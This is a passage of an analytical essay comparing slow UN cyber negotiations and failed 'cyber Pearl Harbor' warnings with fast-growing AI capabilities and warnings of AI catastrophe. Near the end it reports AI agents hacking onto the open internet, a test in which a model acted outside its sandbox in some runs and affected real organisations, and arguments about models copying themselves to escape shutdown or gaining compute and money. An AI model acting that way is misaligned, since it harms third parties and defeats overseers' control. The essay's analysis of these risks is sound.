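RUSI explains the slow pace differently, arguing that cyberattacks never frightened governments enough. The Cuban Missile Crisis pushed Washington and Moscow into years of serious arms talks, and no cyberattack has had a similar effect. If this is right, a bad enough scare over AI could speed up agreement. The cyber record gives this some support, since the second GGE succeeded after attacks on Estonia in 2007 and Georgia in 2008 had drawn foreign ministries' attention to the subject. But the scare over election interference in 2016 made agreement harder, because one party to the negotiations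 had interfered in another's election. An AI accident that alarmed every government might therefore help talks, but an American AI agent breaking into Chinese hospitals probably would not.

### A forum with no closing date

The second OEWG had to finish by July 2025, while the Global Mechanism has no end date. EU Cyber Direct argues that this removes the pressure that used to produce agreement, because the OEWG got its results when delegations gave way as a session was about to expire. Tiirmaa-Klaar's account of the sixth GGE is consistent with this, since an annex on international law was among the last questions still open at the end of the talks.

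Deadlines aren't enough, though. The first and fifth GGEs both had them and produced nothing. The OEWG's deadline also led delegates to use much of their bargaining power on what should replace the group. The Mechanism's members no longer need to have that argument, because its review conferences can change how it works but don't decide whether it continues. It runs in five-year cycles, with annual plenaries in the first four years and a review conference in the fifth.

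The annual plenaries could serve as smaller deadlines if states treated them that way. The main obstacle is that some states are content with the existing rules, or with having few of them. Those states lose nothing if a year passes without a text, because a permanent forum can always continue negotiating the next year. RUSI reports a widespread fear that the Mechanism will become the equivalent of the UN's outer space committee, which it calls "famous for its inaction".

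Its first year has been slow. At the organisational session in March 2026, states disagreed over who should appoint the leaders of its two thematic groups, and they resumed the argument in July. UNIDIR lists Nicaragua and Venezuela among those who wanted all member states to elect or approve these leaders, instead of leaving the choice to the chair. The groups are due to meet for the first time on 7–11 December 2026. One of them, led by Australia and Egypt, will consider how new technology affects critical infrastructure. This is probably the easiest way for frontier AI to get onto the agenda.

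### What frontier AI did in the meantime

In March 2026, the month of that organisational session, the ARC Prize Foundation launched a reasoning test called ARC-AGI-3. People could solve all of its environments, but frontier models scored under 1%. By November, when the thematic groups had still not met, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). With a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, it scored 100%.

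A single test can exaggerate the pace of AI progress. Designers of new tests look for tasks that current models can't do, so scores start near zero, and they often rise steeply once models begin to solve some of the tasks.

A broader measure is the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the evaluation group arrives at it:

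1. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take.
2. It runs an AI agent on each task, usually six times.
3. It fits a curve showing how the agent's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer for humans.
4. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the agent's time horizon.

A two-hour horizon therefore means that the agent has about an even chance of completing a task that takes an expert two hours, not that the agent works for two hours.

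*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes models as improving fast and getting harder to measure. In July the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a UN-created group of 40 experts, cited a study in which the length of certain software tasks that AI models could complete doubled every four to seven months. The British AI Security Institute's February estimate of the doubling time for cyber tasks, 4.7 months, falls within that range.

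If the length doubles every *d* months, talks that last *T* months span *T*/*d* doublings, and the length grows by a factor of 2^(*T*/*d*).

| Doubling time | During a one-year GGE | During a four-year OEWG |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.7 doublings (about 3 times as long) | 6.9 doublings (about 120 times) |
| 4.7 months | 2.6 doublings (about 6 times) | 10.2 doublings (about 1,200 times) |
| 4 months | 3 doublings (8 times) | 12 doublings (about 4,100 times) |

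The doubling time seems fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human task-completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons of individual models were much less certain.

It is less clear how much progress each doubling represents, because the 12 doublings in the last row are not equal steps. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute ones is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

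The most serious challenge comes from data on real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's measure with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths are 33 times those OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times Google's. This is a large error when predicting how AI will affect office work next year.

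The gap between benchmarks and real work matters less for a comparison with the UN. A factor of 33 to 41 is a little over five doublings, which take between 20 and 38 months at the rates above. Even if AI in real work lagged that far behind the benchmarks, it would make up the difference within the lifetime of one OEWG. The lag could be longer, because Naam also finds the gap growing. OpenAI's internal figure rose much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. But AI's performance in real work would have to improve many times more slowly than its benchmark results for the models at the end of a four-year negotiation to be similar to those at the start.

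### Which rules suffer from delay

Slow negotiation is most damaging to rules that describe the technology. Suppose governments open talks on extra safeguards for any agent whose time horizon is eight times that of today's best. Time horizons would have to double three times to reach that level, which would take 12 to 21 months. A one-year GGE could finish in time, but an OEWG would still be negotiating two years after the first such agent appeared. To set a threshold that was still ahead of the best models after four years, negotiators would have to choose a level between 120 and 4,100 times today's, with little idea where in that range it should be.

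An outdated capability threshold covers almost every new model, including many that nobody worries about. A threshold based on the computing power used in training, like the one in the US export rule of January 2025, can instead miss dangerous models if developers learn to get the same ability from less computing.

Tests of AI capability also become outdated quickly. According to the UN panel, the best score on FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. A treaty that named this test at the start of 2025 would now rely on a test that can barely distinguish a strong model from a stronger one. The panel adds that tests can lose their value because models may have memorised published answers, and because some models can detect when they are being tested. Even METR, which specialises in this kind of testing, has warned since May 2026 that its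 measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

Lists of controlled items have a similar weakness, as the Wassenaar controls on hacking tools showed. Rules about use and outcomes tend to last longer. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has both kinds of rule. It bans toxic chemicals for any purpose it doesn't permit, whatever their formula, and it lists particular chemicals that states must declare to inspectors. When attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England, in March 2018, the general ban covered the attack, but Novichoks weren't on the list. The member states added them in November 2019, and the change took effect in June 2020, more than two years after the attack.

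An AI agreement could contain rules of the second kind. Governments could ban the use of AI to develop biological weapons, as Amodei proposed to the Security Council, or require a developer to tell a foreign government promptly when an agent has broken into its systems. Neither rule depends on how capable a model is, so neither would need rewriting when a better model came out. Harm could still happen before the rules exist, but they would be as useful five years after adoption as at the start.

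Outcome rules also have problems. Devanny (2025) says in *Two (or Too Many) Cheers for UN Cyber Diplomacy?* that the eleven norms read like "perfunctory, self-evident truths" and that states routinely ignore some of them. Their general wording is part of why they have lasted and why states find them easy to sign. An outcome rule can also go out of date if its wording assumes how the harm will happen, as the norm against intentional damage to critical infrastructure does.

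Governments also need rules that set a test and a threshold, because inspectors who want to stop a dangerous model before anyone misuses it must be able to recognise one. The agreement should state the purpose of these rules and leave the numbers to a body that can change them without renegotiating the agreement.

### A UN rule that took about two years

The UN already has a fairly similar body for cars, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations in Geneva. It adopted UN Regulation 155 on vehicle cybersecurity in June 2020, about two years after a task force produced the first full draft. Supporters of UN rules on AI can cite this as evidence that the UN need not be slow.

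The regulation requires a carmaker to have a system for managing cyber risks throughout a vehicle's life. A national authority inspects the system and issues a certificate that lasts at most three years. The carmaker must then show that it has dealt with the risks in each new type of vehicle before selling it. In 2024, Porsche stopped selling the petrol Macan in the EU because updating the ageing design to comply would have cost too much.

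The regulation was narrow and technical, which helped. It covers one kind of product, regulators had been approving vehicle types for decades, and no country's military power depended on the outcome. The regulation also focuses more on what a carmaker must manage than on which technology to use, so it doesn't need rewriting for every new car model.

But the forum had another advantage over the cyber talks, its voting rule. Under the agreement behind its regulations, a four-fifths majority can adopt one, and a country that disagrees can decline to apply it but can't block it for the others. The disadvantage is that neither the United States nor China, where most frontier developers are based, is a party to the agreement. Similar regulations for AI might still reach their companies' hosted models through the markets where they sell, as the vehicle regulations reach foreign carmakers that want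 to sell in Europe.

The two years from draft to adoption also understate how long the process took. The task force began work in December 2016, three and a half years before adoption, and the EU applied the regulation to all new cars only from July 2024. The industry could accept that pace because a car design stays on sale for years. At the rates above, the length of tasks that AI can complete would double 3.4 to 6 times in the two years between draft and adoption alone.

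Smaller groups can also avoid the veto, and Devanny expects more from them than from the UN. The September 2015 US–China deal on commercial espionage needed only two governments, and the G20 soon endorsed the same principle. But according to RUSI, the deal collapsed after a few months, when Chinese organisations resumed stealing trade secrets. The two governments had never agreed on when national security justified such theft, which longer negotiations might have revealed.

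### The UN's scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN has sometimes worked quickly on AI. The General Assembly created the scientific panel in August 2025 and appointed its members in February 2026. The members published a preliminary report on 1 July, less than five months after their appointment, while the cyber talks took six years to reach their first expert meeting.

The panel could work faster than diplomats because its members serve in a personal capacity, so no government can veto a sentence, and because they describe the evidence without recommending policies. The report represents a broad consensus, but "no member is expected to endorse every single point". In the GGE, by contrast, a state had to accept, or at least not oppose, the entire text.

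A shared description of the evidence can still help negotiators. Most governments can't test frontier models themselves, so without such a report they would depend on what developers or larger countries chose to tell them. The panel itself partly depends on developers, and it points out that even government experts mainly see the test results that developers decide to share.

The panel warns of an "evidence dilemma" that limits how much its own speed can help. Policymakers need evidence to make good decisions, but by the time they have it, it may be too late to act. This is especially hard for a process that runs on consensus, because a state that doesn't want a rule can always ask for more evidence, often with good reason. Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "do not wait" at the launch (UN News, 2026).

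The panel will also have trouble keeping its report current. The United Nations (2026) announced a first comprehensive report for 2027, and according to the web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, the next annual report will inform a meeting in May. That is ten months after the first, enough time for 1.4 to 2.5 doublings. The panel has started publishing short briefs on particular subjects between reports, which seems wise.

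Governments discussed the preliminary report within a week of its release, at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. The Dialogue is a forum for discussion, and it adopted no rules. *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) quotes the co-chairs' summary, published in September, in which they acknowledged that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance".

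The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3–4 May 2027. Its co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, have a harder job than their predecessors because they must get governments to agree on "common understandings on priority areas" in time for a UN review in September 2027. If they succeed, governments will have agreed on what to work on first 14 months after the Geneva meeting. Over those 14 months, at the rates above, the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete would grow by a factor of 4 to 11.

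## Warnings of a "Cyber Pearl Harbor" and what happened instead

According to RUSI, the UN talks have been slow because cyberattacks have never frightened governments enough. Since 1991, American officials and security experts have predicted a "cyber Pearl Harbor", a sudden cyberattack that would kill many people or paralyse the country. (The name comes from Japan's surprise attack on the US fleet in Hawaii in 1941.) No such cyberattack has happened. Hackers have done a lot of harm, but most of it has been financial, and the known deaths have been few and hard to trace to hacking.

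### What the warnings predicted

*Media, Fear and the Hyperreal* (Conway, 2008) traces the phrase to Winn Schwartau, a security consultant who warned Congress of an "electronic Pearl Harbor" in 1991. He said that government and business computers had almost no protection. In *Information Warfare* (1994), he also warned of password theft, industrial espionage and weapons that disable electronics with bursts of energy.

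Later warnings focused on power, telephones and other essential services. In 1998, members of the hacker group L0pht told a U.S. Senate committee that a small, skilled team with enough resources could shut down communications and utilities. Another witness, the computer security expert Peter Neumann, agreed that "massive coordinated attacks on our infrastructure are possible". Neither was predicting an imminent attack.

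Journalists and analysts imagined how such an attack might unfold. Conway describes a 1998 magazine story by the military analyst John Arquilla, in which power failures lead to traffic deaths and an explosion at a chemical plant. The attackers are several states, including North Korea and Iraq, helped by a Colombian drug cartel. In a scenario from a 2003 book by the journalist Dan Verton, al-Qaida works with Russian hackers and disgruntled energy workers, and some areas take months to recover.

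Leon Panetta made the best-known prediction. In 2011, as director of the CIA, he told senators that the next Pearl Harbor "could very well be a cyberattack" on the power grid and the security and financial systems, as *Is Cyberattack the Next Pearl Harbor?* (2016) recalls. The speech he gave as defence secretary in October 2012, Panetta (2012), in *Defending the Nation from Cyber Attack*, was more specific. Attackers could:

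- derail passenger trains, or trains carrying lethal chemicals
- contaminate the water supply in major cities
- shut down the power grid across large parts of the country

In the worst case, the attackers would do several of these at once, together with a physical attack. Panetta said intruders had already got into some of the control systems that run such services. He gave no date or probability for a major attack, and said the attacker could be a state or an extremist group. He also wanted Congress to pass a cybersecurity bill. Brookings' *Pentagon Chief Reveals ‘Classified’ Cyber Threats … That You Read in August* points out that security websites had published his newly declassified information two months earlier.

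Panetta repeated the warning in 2019. Other people have applied the phrase to past events, real or alleged. *The Russian ‘Cyber Pearl Harbor’ That Wasn’t* (Lawson and Valeriano, 2020) lists three examples: the Chinese theft of US government personnel records revealed in 2015, a false claim that foreign countries had rigged voting machines in 2020, and the Russian break-ins through SolarWinds software that year. The two real cases were espionage, and neither caused the death and destruction that Panetta had described.

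### Who spread the warning

The fullest history of the phrase is *Cyber Pearl Harbor* (Lawson and Middleton, 2019), which uses rhetorical and content analysis to trace it through American public debate from 1991 to 2016. Lawson and Middleton found that the phrase nearly always referred to catastrophic physical damage from attacks on critical infrastructure, and that this meaning hardly changed over the period. Government officials did most to promote it, and news media repeated their claims uncritically. The claims were often vague about who would attack and often lacked evidence.

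Conway gives the media a larger role, arguing that they helped create the threat as well as report it. She searched major world newspapers and found 105 uses of the phrase and its variants between 1994 and 2004. That is about ten a year across all the papers, which seems few for a scare. Officials probably mattered more, because they could present a scenario as the conclusion of secret intelligence.

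The evidence for these warnings was sometimes weak. In the late 1990s, newspapers and official reports repeated the claim that hackers had broken into Pentagon computers 250,000 times in 1995. According to *An Electronic Pearl Harbor?* in Issues in Science and Technology, a Pentagon agency had received about 500 reports of intrusions and multiplied by 500 because it believed that people reported only 0.2% of them. The investigator who had led the best-known case called the result bogus, partly because it counted harmless probes and users' own mistakes.

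The same article casts doubt on Eligible Receiver, a 1997 exercise in which a team of about 35 had to prove that it could take down the country's power system, without doing so. The Pentagon said the team had succeeded but wouldn't release the proof. The article also notes that a main author of a report recommending $580 million for security research was an executive at a company that sold security services. The warnings could still have been true, but outsiders had little way to check them.

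In *Is Pearl Harbor still a valid cyber metaphor* (C4ISRNET, 2019), Lawson and Middleton argue that the phrase did harm because fear of attacks on infrastructure distracted the United States from the kind of operation Russia ran during the 2016 election. This is plausible but hard to prove. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, had told Congress before the election that a "cyber Armageddon" was not the real threat. At least one very senior official was therefore focused on other threats, and Russia still succeeded.

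### Attacks on power and hospitals

The warnings that hackers could cut off electricity were correct. In December 2015, hackers switched off substations in western Ukraine, and about 225,000 customers lost power for up to six hours, according to US investigators who interviewed the utilities. The attackers had spent months inside the utilities' networks, and engineers restored much of the power by driving to the substations and closing the switches by hand. A second attack a year later blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour.

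WannaCry spread around the world in May 2017, and NotPetya followed in June. WannaCry, a form of ransomware, forced British hospitals to turn patients away. The National Audit Office, which checks British government spending, estimated that the health service had cancelled about 19,000 appointments. In February 2024, criminals attacked Change Healthcare, which processes a large share of American medical claims, and many pharmacies and clinics went weeks without normal payments.

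Deaths are much harder to count. When ransomware hit a Düsseldorf hospital in September 2020, an ambulance had to take a critically ill woman to another city, and she died. Prosecutors considered a homicide case but concluded that she would probably have died anyway. In 2024 a cyberattack on a laboratory company caused a long wait for a patient's blood test, and in 2025 a London hospital trust confirmed that the wait had contributed to the patient's death.

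Other deaths show up only in statistics. Claire McGlave, Hannah Neprash and Sayeh Nikpay of the University of Minnesota compared patients at American hospitals during ransomware attacks with similar patients at other times and places. They estimated that the attacks killed between 42 and 67 people on Medicare, the US insurance programme for older people, from 2016 to 2021. Deaths among younger patients and in other countries would add to that total. The Pearl Harbor comparison makes these deaths easy to overlook, because they happen a few at a time and nobody sees them as an attack on the nation.

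Events since the start of 2025 have not changed the overall picture, but three of them are relevant:

- **Jaguar Land Rover, 2025:** An attack stopped the carmaker's production for about five weeks. Britain's Cyber Monitoring Centre put the cost to the British economy at £1.9 billion, spread over some 5,000 organisations.
- **Poland, December 2025:** Attackers damaged control equipment at more than 30 wind and solar farms and got into a plant that heats the homes of almost half a million people. Neither the power nor the heat went off.
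- **Caracas, January 2026:** Parts of the city lost power during the US raid that captured Nicolás Maduro, and President Trump hinted that American technical skill was responsible. If hackers did it, this is the closest case yet to Panetta's combination of a cyberattack and a physical one, although the US government has not published how it was done.

### What the worst outbreaks cost

Insurers and governments long argued about cyber catastrophes without a list of past ones. *Rewriting History* (Johansmeyer, 2026) lists 24 from 1998 to 2024, each of which cost its many victims a total of at least $800 million in 2025 prices. Together they cost about $356 billion, an average of $14.8 billion each.

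The most expensive cyberattacks were two email worms, SoBig in 2003 and MyDoom in 2004, which cost about $73 billion each. NotPetya cost $13 billion, based on a White House estimate, and WannaCry cost $5.2 billion, based on an estimate from the analytics company Cyence. Natural disasters cost $318 billion in 2024 alone, according to War on the Rocks. *What Does Cyber Catastrophe Cost* (2026) makes a comparison with war, citing an estimate of about $100 billion for physical damage in Ukraine in the first year of Russia's full-scale invasion.

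Johansmeyer acknowledges that the data are weak. The 93 estimates behind the list come from 20 sources, many of them popular articles about the worst viruses in history. For the Chernobyl virus of 1998, the only source gave a range from $250 million to "several billion", and he picked $1 billion. The three largest totals rely heavily on mi2g, a security firm that critics accused of spreading fear. The figure for Change Healthcare is what its owner, UnitedHealth, expected the attack to cost it. UnitedHealth later reported almost twice as much, and neither figure includes losses at clinics and pharmacies.

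Johansmeyer also finds that cyber catastrophes have become much less costly, but this finding depends more on which cost estimates he chose. Where published estimates disagreed widely, he picked a figure near the top of the range for five early events and near the bottom for two recent ones, MOVEit and CrowdStrike. The last column below shows the result of reversing those seven choices and leaving the rest unchanged.

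| Period | Events | Johansmeyer's total | Total with the seven choices reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998–2004 | 14 | $293 billion | $176 billion |
| 2005–2012 | 3 | $39 billion | $39 billion |
| 2013–2024 | 7 | $24 billion | $43 billion |

The fall is smaller in the last column but still large. It would remain even with the highest published estimate for NotPetya, $57 billion before inflation, which Johansmeyer rejects as an outlier. He also had a good reason for the low MOVEit figure. He notes in *Recent cyber catastrophes show an intensifying trend* that the high estimate implied a $200 million loss for one reinsurance company, nearly 80% of its annual life and health premiums, but the company had announced no such loss.

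The list also includes CrowdStrike, which was a faulty software update rather than an attack. It leaves out large losses from attacks on a single victim, so it might exclude the attack on Jaguar Land Rover, which by Johansmeyer's figures cost more than any of the four events of 2023 and 2024. Companies now often lose money because one crucial supplier or customer has stopped working, and a list of mass outbreaks can miss those losses.

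### The case for the warnings

Defenders of the warnings can point to Volt Typhoon, a group of Chinese state hackers. In February 2024, US agencies reported that the group had broken into communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and kept access to some of them for at least five years. Its choice of targets made little sense for ordinary spying, and the agencies concluded that it was preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis or war. China denied involvement.

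This is close to what Panetta described in 2012. However, most of the known access was to office networks, and the hackers would still have had to reach the control systems and make them do something harmful. The agencies believed the hackers were in a position to try.

A second argument is that 35 years is a short time to observe a rare event. If a catastrophe had a 2% chance of happening each year, the chance of avoiding one for 35 years would be 0.98^35, or about 49%. At 20% a year, it would be about 1 in 2,500. The record is therefore strong evidence against the view that a cyber Pearl Harbor was imminent in the 1990s, but hardly any evidence against the view that one was unlikely in any given year and still worth preparing for. Panetta's speech mostly fits the second view, although he also described the situation as "a pre-9/11 moment".

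The risk may also have grown. The American Academy of Actuaries' *The economic impact of extreme cyber risks* warns against relying on past losses, because so many organisations now share the same technology that one flaw can affect millions of users. In 2023 Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, published a scenario in which an attack on the financial system costs the world $3.5 trillion over five years, about 48 times as much as SoBig. Johansmeyer gives such figures little credit because they are extrapolated from so few past losses. That is a fair criticism of the number, but it doesn't show that such an attack is impossible.

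### Why the catastrophe has not come

There are four main explanations, and more than one of them could be true.

States have held back from crippling cyberattacks. The political scientist Erik Gartzke argued that such an attack on the United States would make sense only for a country prepared to face the US military. Volt Typhoon fits this argument well, since the group had access for years and didn't use it to disrupt anything. Johansmeyer estimates in *State-Actor Cyber Catastrophes* that cyber catastrophes caused by states cost only $40 billion over 26 years.

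**Lasting physical damage is difficult.** Thomas Rid, who co-wrote the 2014 paper on attribution, is the best-known advocate of this view. Watkins writes in *Cyber peace* that Rid defines cyber war as a potentially lethal political act of force carried out through malicious code, and holds that no attack so far has qualified. Code has no explosive force of its own, so an attacker has to find a machine that can do damage and learn how to misuse it. American government researchers did this in 2007, when they wrecked a large diesel generator by sending it commands, but they owned the generator and knew exactly how it worked. An attacker who wanted to black out half a country would need similar knowledge of many different sites.

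**People repair things quickly.** Ukrainian engineers restored power within hours. Shamoon, the attack that most alarmed Panetta, ruined 30,000 computers at the Saudi state oil company, but the company replaced them and kept pumping oil. *Beyond Cyber-Doom* (Lawson, 2011) draws on military history and disaster research to argue that people also cope better than the scenarios assume.

**The warnings may have worked.** In a preface from 2000, Schwartau accepted that the electronic Pearl Harbor had not happened. He credited the debate with producing more security than he had thought possible, but wrote a few lines later that corporate security was no better. The later record is also mixed. Congress never passed the bill that Panetta called essential, but the government issued voluntary security standards and spent far more on defence.

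These explanations lead to different expectations, so evidence could help to separate them.

| Explanation | What it would lead one to expect | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint | Intruders who have access but don't use it, and far worse attacks once a war begins | Volt Typhoon fits the first part, and Ukraine fits the second badly |
| Difficulty | Long preparation, failed attempts and limited damage, even in wartime | Ukraine fits well |
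| Quick repair | Successful attacks with short interruptions, and longer ones where no manual backup exists | The power cuts fit, as do the weeks of disruption at Change Healthcare |
| Preparation | Less harm to well-defended organisations than to similar ones with poor defences | Little public evidence, because defenders seldom publish what they stopped |

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 is the most useful test. Russia was bombing power stations, so it was clearly willing to leave Ukrainians without electricity. Its hackers also disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems as the invasion began, and in December 2023 they cut off Ukraine's largest mobile phone company for several days. But missiles did almost all of the lasting damage to the power grid. This suggests that, at least for Russia, the difficulty of cyberattacks and the speed of repairs explain the absence of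 a "Cyber Pearl Harbor" better than restraint does. Preparation probably helped as well, because Ukraine had been under attack for eight years and foreign companies and governments were helping to defend it.

The same reasoning may not apply to China and the United States. China may have better hackers for this purpose, American utilities have had far less practice, and some can no longer run their equipment by hand. Short of a war, the best evidence would come from realistic tests on working equipment, whose results independent engineers could examine. The Pentagon could have started in 1997 by publishing more of the results of its Eligible Receiver exercise.

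## What the cyber record says about warnings of AI catastrophe

Sceptics about AI catastrophe can make a good argument from the fact that no cyber Pearl Harbor has happened. People with budgets or contracts at stake warned of one for 35 years, often on evidence that outsiders couldn't see. Warnings about AI look similar. Many come from companies that sell AI, they often concern models the public can't use, and they tend to place the danger a year or two ahead.

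### The sceptics' case

Several security specialists argued along these lines in September 2026, after AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and other companies had hacked their way onto the open internet. *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne, who took the break-ins seriously but not the conclusions people drew from them. He says "doomers" reason that AI will be able to hack everything, therefore control everything, and therefore kill everyone. Each inference needs its own argument, and the cyber record counts against the step from hacking to control, because hackers have been getting into power companies for years without gaining much control over the power supply.

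Ciaran Martin, the former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, criticised Dario Amodei's prediction that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could build a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) capable of "taking over the entire internet". Martin called this "not a credible warning", because it didn't explain how the break-ins would work, how the botnet would survive, or how it would escape the police. The criticism seems fair. Like Panetta's warnings, the prediction is also hard to test, because it only says what could happen. If no such botnet has appeared by September 2027, Amodei can still say that one could have.

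Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic over safety, told CBS News that people could not unplug a frontier model after deployment because it would copy itself to thousands of other computers. Matt Tait, formerly of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, replied that Anthropic's best models need machines that are in effect supercomputers, and put the chance of a model escaping to run elsewhere at zero. His reply is a good answer to the idea of a model hiding on home computers, but zero is too low. Companies rent out such supercomputers over the internet, and a model that can steal passwords might get into a customer's account. An agent can also do damage elsewhere while the model behind it stays in its developer's data centre.

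The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader case in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They expect AI to be transformative in the way electricity and the internet were, not to become a superintelligence. They think the abilities a model shows in tests turn into real-world power only slowly, because people and institutions have to adopt it first. They would rather make society better at absorbing shocks than keep the technology scarce. Their argument is stronger than the charge that the warnings are hype, because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives.

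That charge is common, though. Brennan (2026), in *Anthropic AI warning dismissed by Trinity expert as 'clever marketing trick'*, reports Irish experts' doubts about the evidence that advanced AI could escape human control. O'Connell (2026), in *AI warnings sound like a drunk on a street corner*, complains that people who issue warnings never seem able to name a project or company to shut down. O'Callahan (2026), who signed an AI safety petition in July, replies in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* that he believes the other signatories he knows are sincere. They probably are, but Panetta may well have been sincere when he warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor", and sincerity doesn't make a warning accurate.

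Some warnings of AI catastrophe are hard to dismiss as marketing. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) writes that humanity may not survive the arrival of AI agents smarter than any person. Benton was leaving for METR, the evaluation group, so had less reason to advertise Anthropic's products, although a career in AI safety also depends on people taking the danger seriously. The specialists who pushed back also have interests, since SentinelOne sells protection against hackers. Motives are a reason to check a claim more carefully, but they don't show whether it is true.

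### How much a quiet record proves

Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough estimate of the probability of an event that has never happened. It assumes that the event has the same unknown chance every year, and that every value from 0 to 100% seemed equally likely before anyone looked at the record. If the event happened in *s* of the past *n* years, the estimated chance that it happens next year is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

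For example, after 35 years without a cyber Pearl Harbor, the chance of one in the next year under Laplace's rule of succession is (0 + 1)/(35 + 2), or about 2.7%. On the same assumptions, the chance of at least one in the next ten years is 10/46, or about 22%.

These figures aren't forecasts. The rule starts by treating a 90% annual chance as just as likely as a 1% chance, which few people would accept. A common alternative starts with half an imaginary event instead of a whole one and gives 0.5/36, or about 1.4% a year. The real chance has also surely changed since 1991, but no reasonable version of the calculation gives zero.

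The rule is even less useful for AI because the record is so short. Four years have passed since the release of ChatGPT, and the rule turns four years without a catastrophe into an annual risk of 1/6, or about 17%. That number mostly reflects the starting assumption, so it is not a sound estimate of the risk from AI. Nor are those four years good evidence of safety.

Human extinction raises a further problem, because nobody would be left to record it. Anyone who looks back will find that no warning of extinction has come true, whether the danger was large or small. The absence of smaller disasters is more informative, because those would leave survivors to record them.

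### How much a warning is worth

A history of false alarms should change how people react to the next warning. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a technology has a 5% chance of being dangerous, and that experts have a 90% chance of warning about it if it is dangerous and a 60% chance if it isn't.

Out of 1,000 such technologies, 50 would be dangerous, and 45 of those would attract warnings. Of the 950 harmless ones, 570 would also attract warnings. Only 45 of the 615 warnings would be right, so a warning raises the probability that a technology is dangerous from 5% to only about 7%. The table shows how this result changes if experts are more or less prone to false alarms.

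| Chance of a warning when there is no danger | Risk before the warning | Risk after the warning |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 32% |
| 60% | 5% | 7% |
| 90% | 5% | 5% |

In the last row, experts are equally likely to warn whether or not a technology is dangerous, so a warning isn't evidence either way and the risk stays at 5%. A warning would lower the risk only if experts were more likely to warn about harmless technologies than dangerous ones. The record of failed warnings is therefore a reason to give the next warning little weight, but not a reason to estimate the risk as lower than the other evidence supports.

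The 60% is also open to dispute because it depends on which warnings one counts. Public health experts warned of a serious pandemic for many years before Covid-19, and someone who started from their record would trust experts more. Some recent AI warnings have also had outside confirmation. O'Connell's column appeared the day after Anthropic and OpenAI announced their findings on cryptography, and its picture caption mocks the advice to change encryption as that week's "doomsday klaxon". But Britain's cybersecurity agency had already called the findings new and valid, and the advice was specific enough to follow.

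Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is a challenge to the 5% estimate itself. The cyber catastrophe may not have happened because modern societies are harder to break than experts think. If so, and if the same resilience would protect against AI, people should start with a lower estimate for AI too.

### Would the same protections work against AI?

The likely reasons are that states held back, lasting damage was hard to cause, people made repairs quickly, and the warnings led to better preparation. The table applies each reason to three dangers, and its judgements are rough.

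| Protection | AI-aided cyberattacks | AI-aided biological weapons | Loss of human control over AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| States hold back | Works on states, but not on most criminals | Works on most states, but not on groups that want mass deaths | Does not work on an unintended act |
| Lasting damage is difficult | Weaker than before | Still strong for beginners | Strong only while models are limited |
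| People repair things quickly | Works unless too much breaks at once | Mostly fails | Works while people can still shut the system down |
| Warnings lead to preparation | Works if defenders get good tools too | Partial | At an early stage |

Fear of retaliation, like public blame, affects only people who choose to act and have something to lose. Most states gave up biological weapons, partly because a disease could spread back to their own people. That risk didn't stop Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that tried to cause mass deaths in the 1990s.

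Human restraint cannot prevent an act that no person chose. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines a test by Britain's AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model acted outside the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model was running without its usual cyber safeguards. Nobody had asked for these actions, so a threat of retaliation could not have deterred anyone from ordering them.

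Attacks that are hard to carry out happen less often, and AI weakens that protection most clearly in hacking. Attackers used to need specialists to study a target and write the code, but tests of Mythos Preview showed that models can now do a good part of that work. Some difficulty remains because attackers can seldom rehearse on the real equipment.

Biological attacks have their own difficulties. The cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its attempt to spread anthrax in Tokyo in 1993 is not known to have made anyone ill. The cult later killed people with the nerve agent sarin. The concern is that AI could help a similar group avoid the mistakes that made the anthrax attack fail.

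A model that escaped human control would need computers, money and a way to avoid notice, all of which are hard to get. But developers are trying to make their models better at long, complicated tasks in general, and each success weakens this protection, whereas hacking a power station never became easier nearly as quickly.

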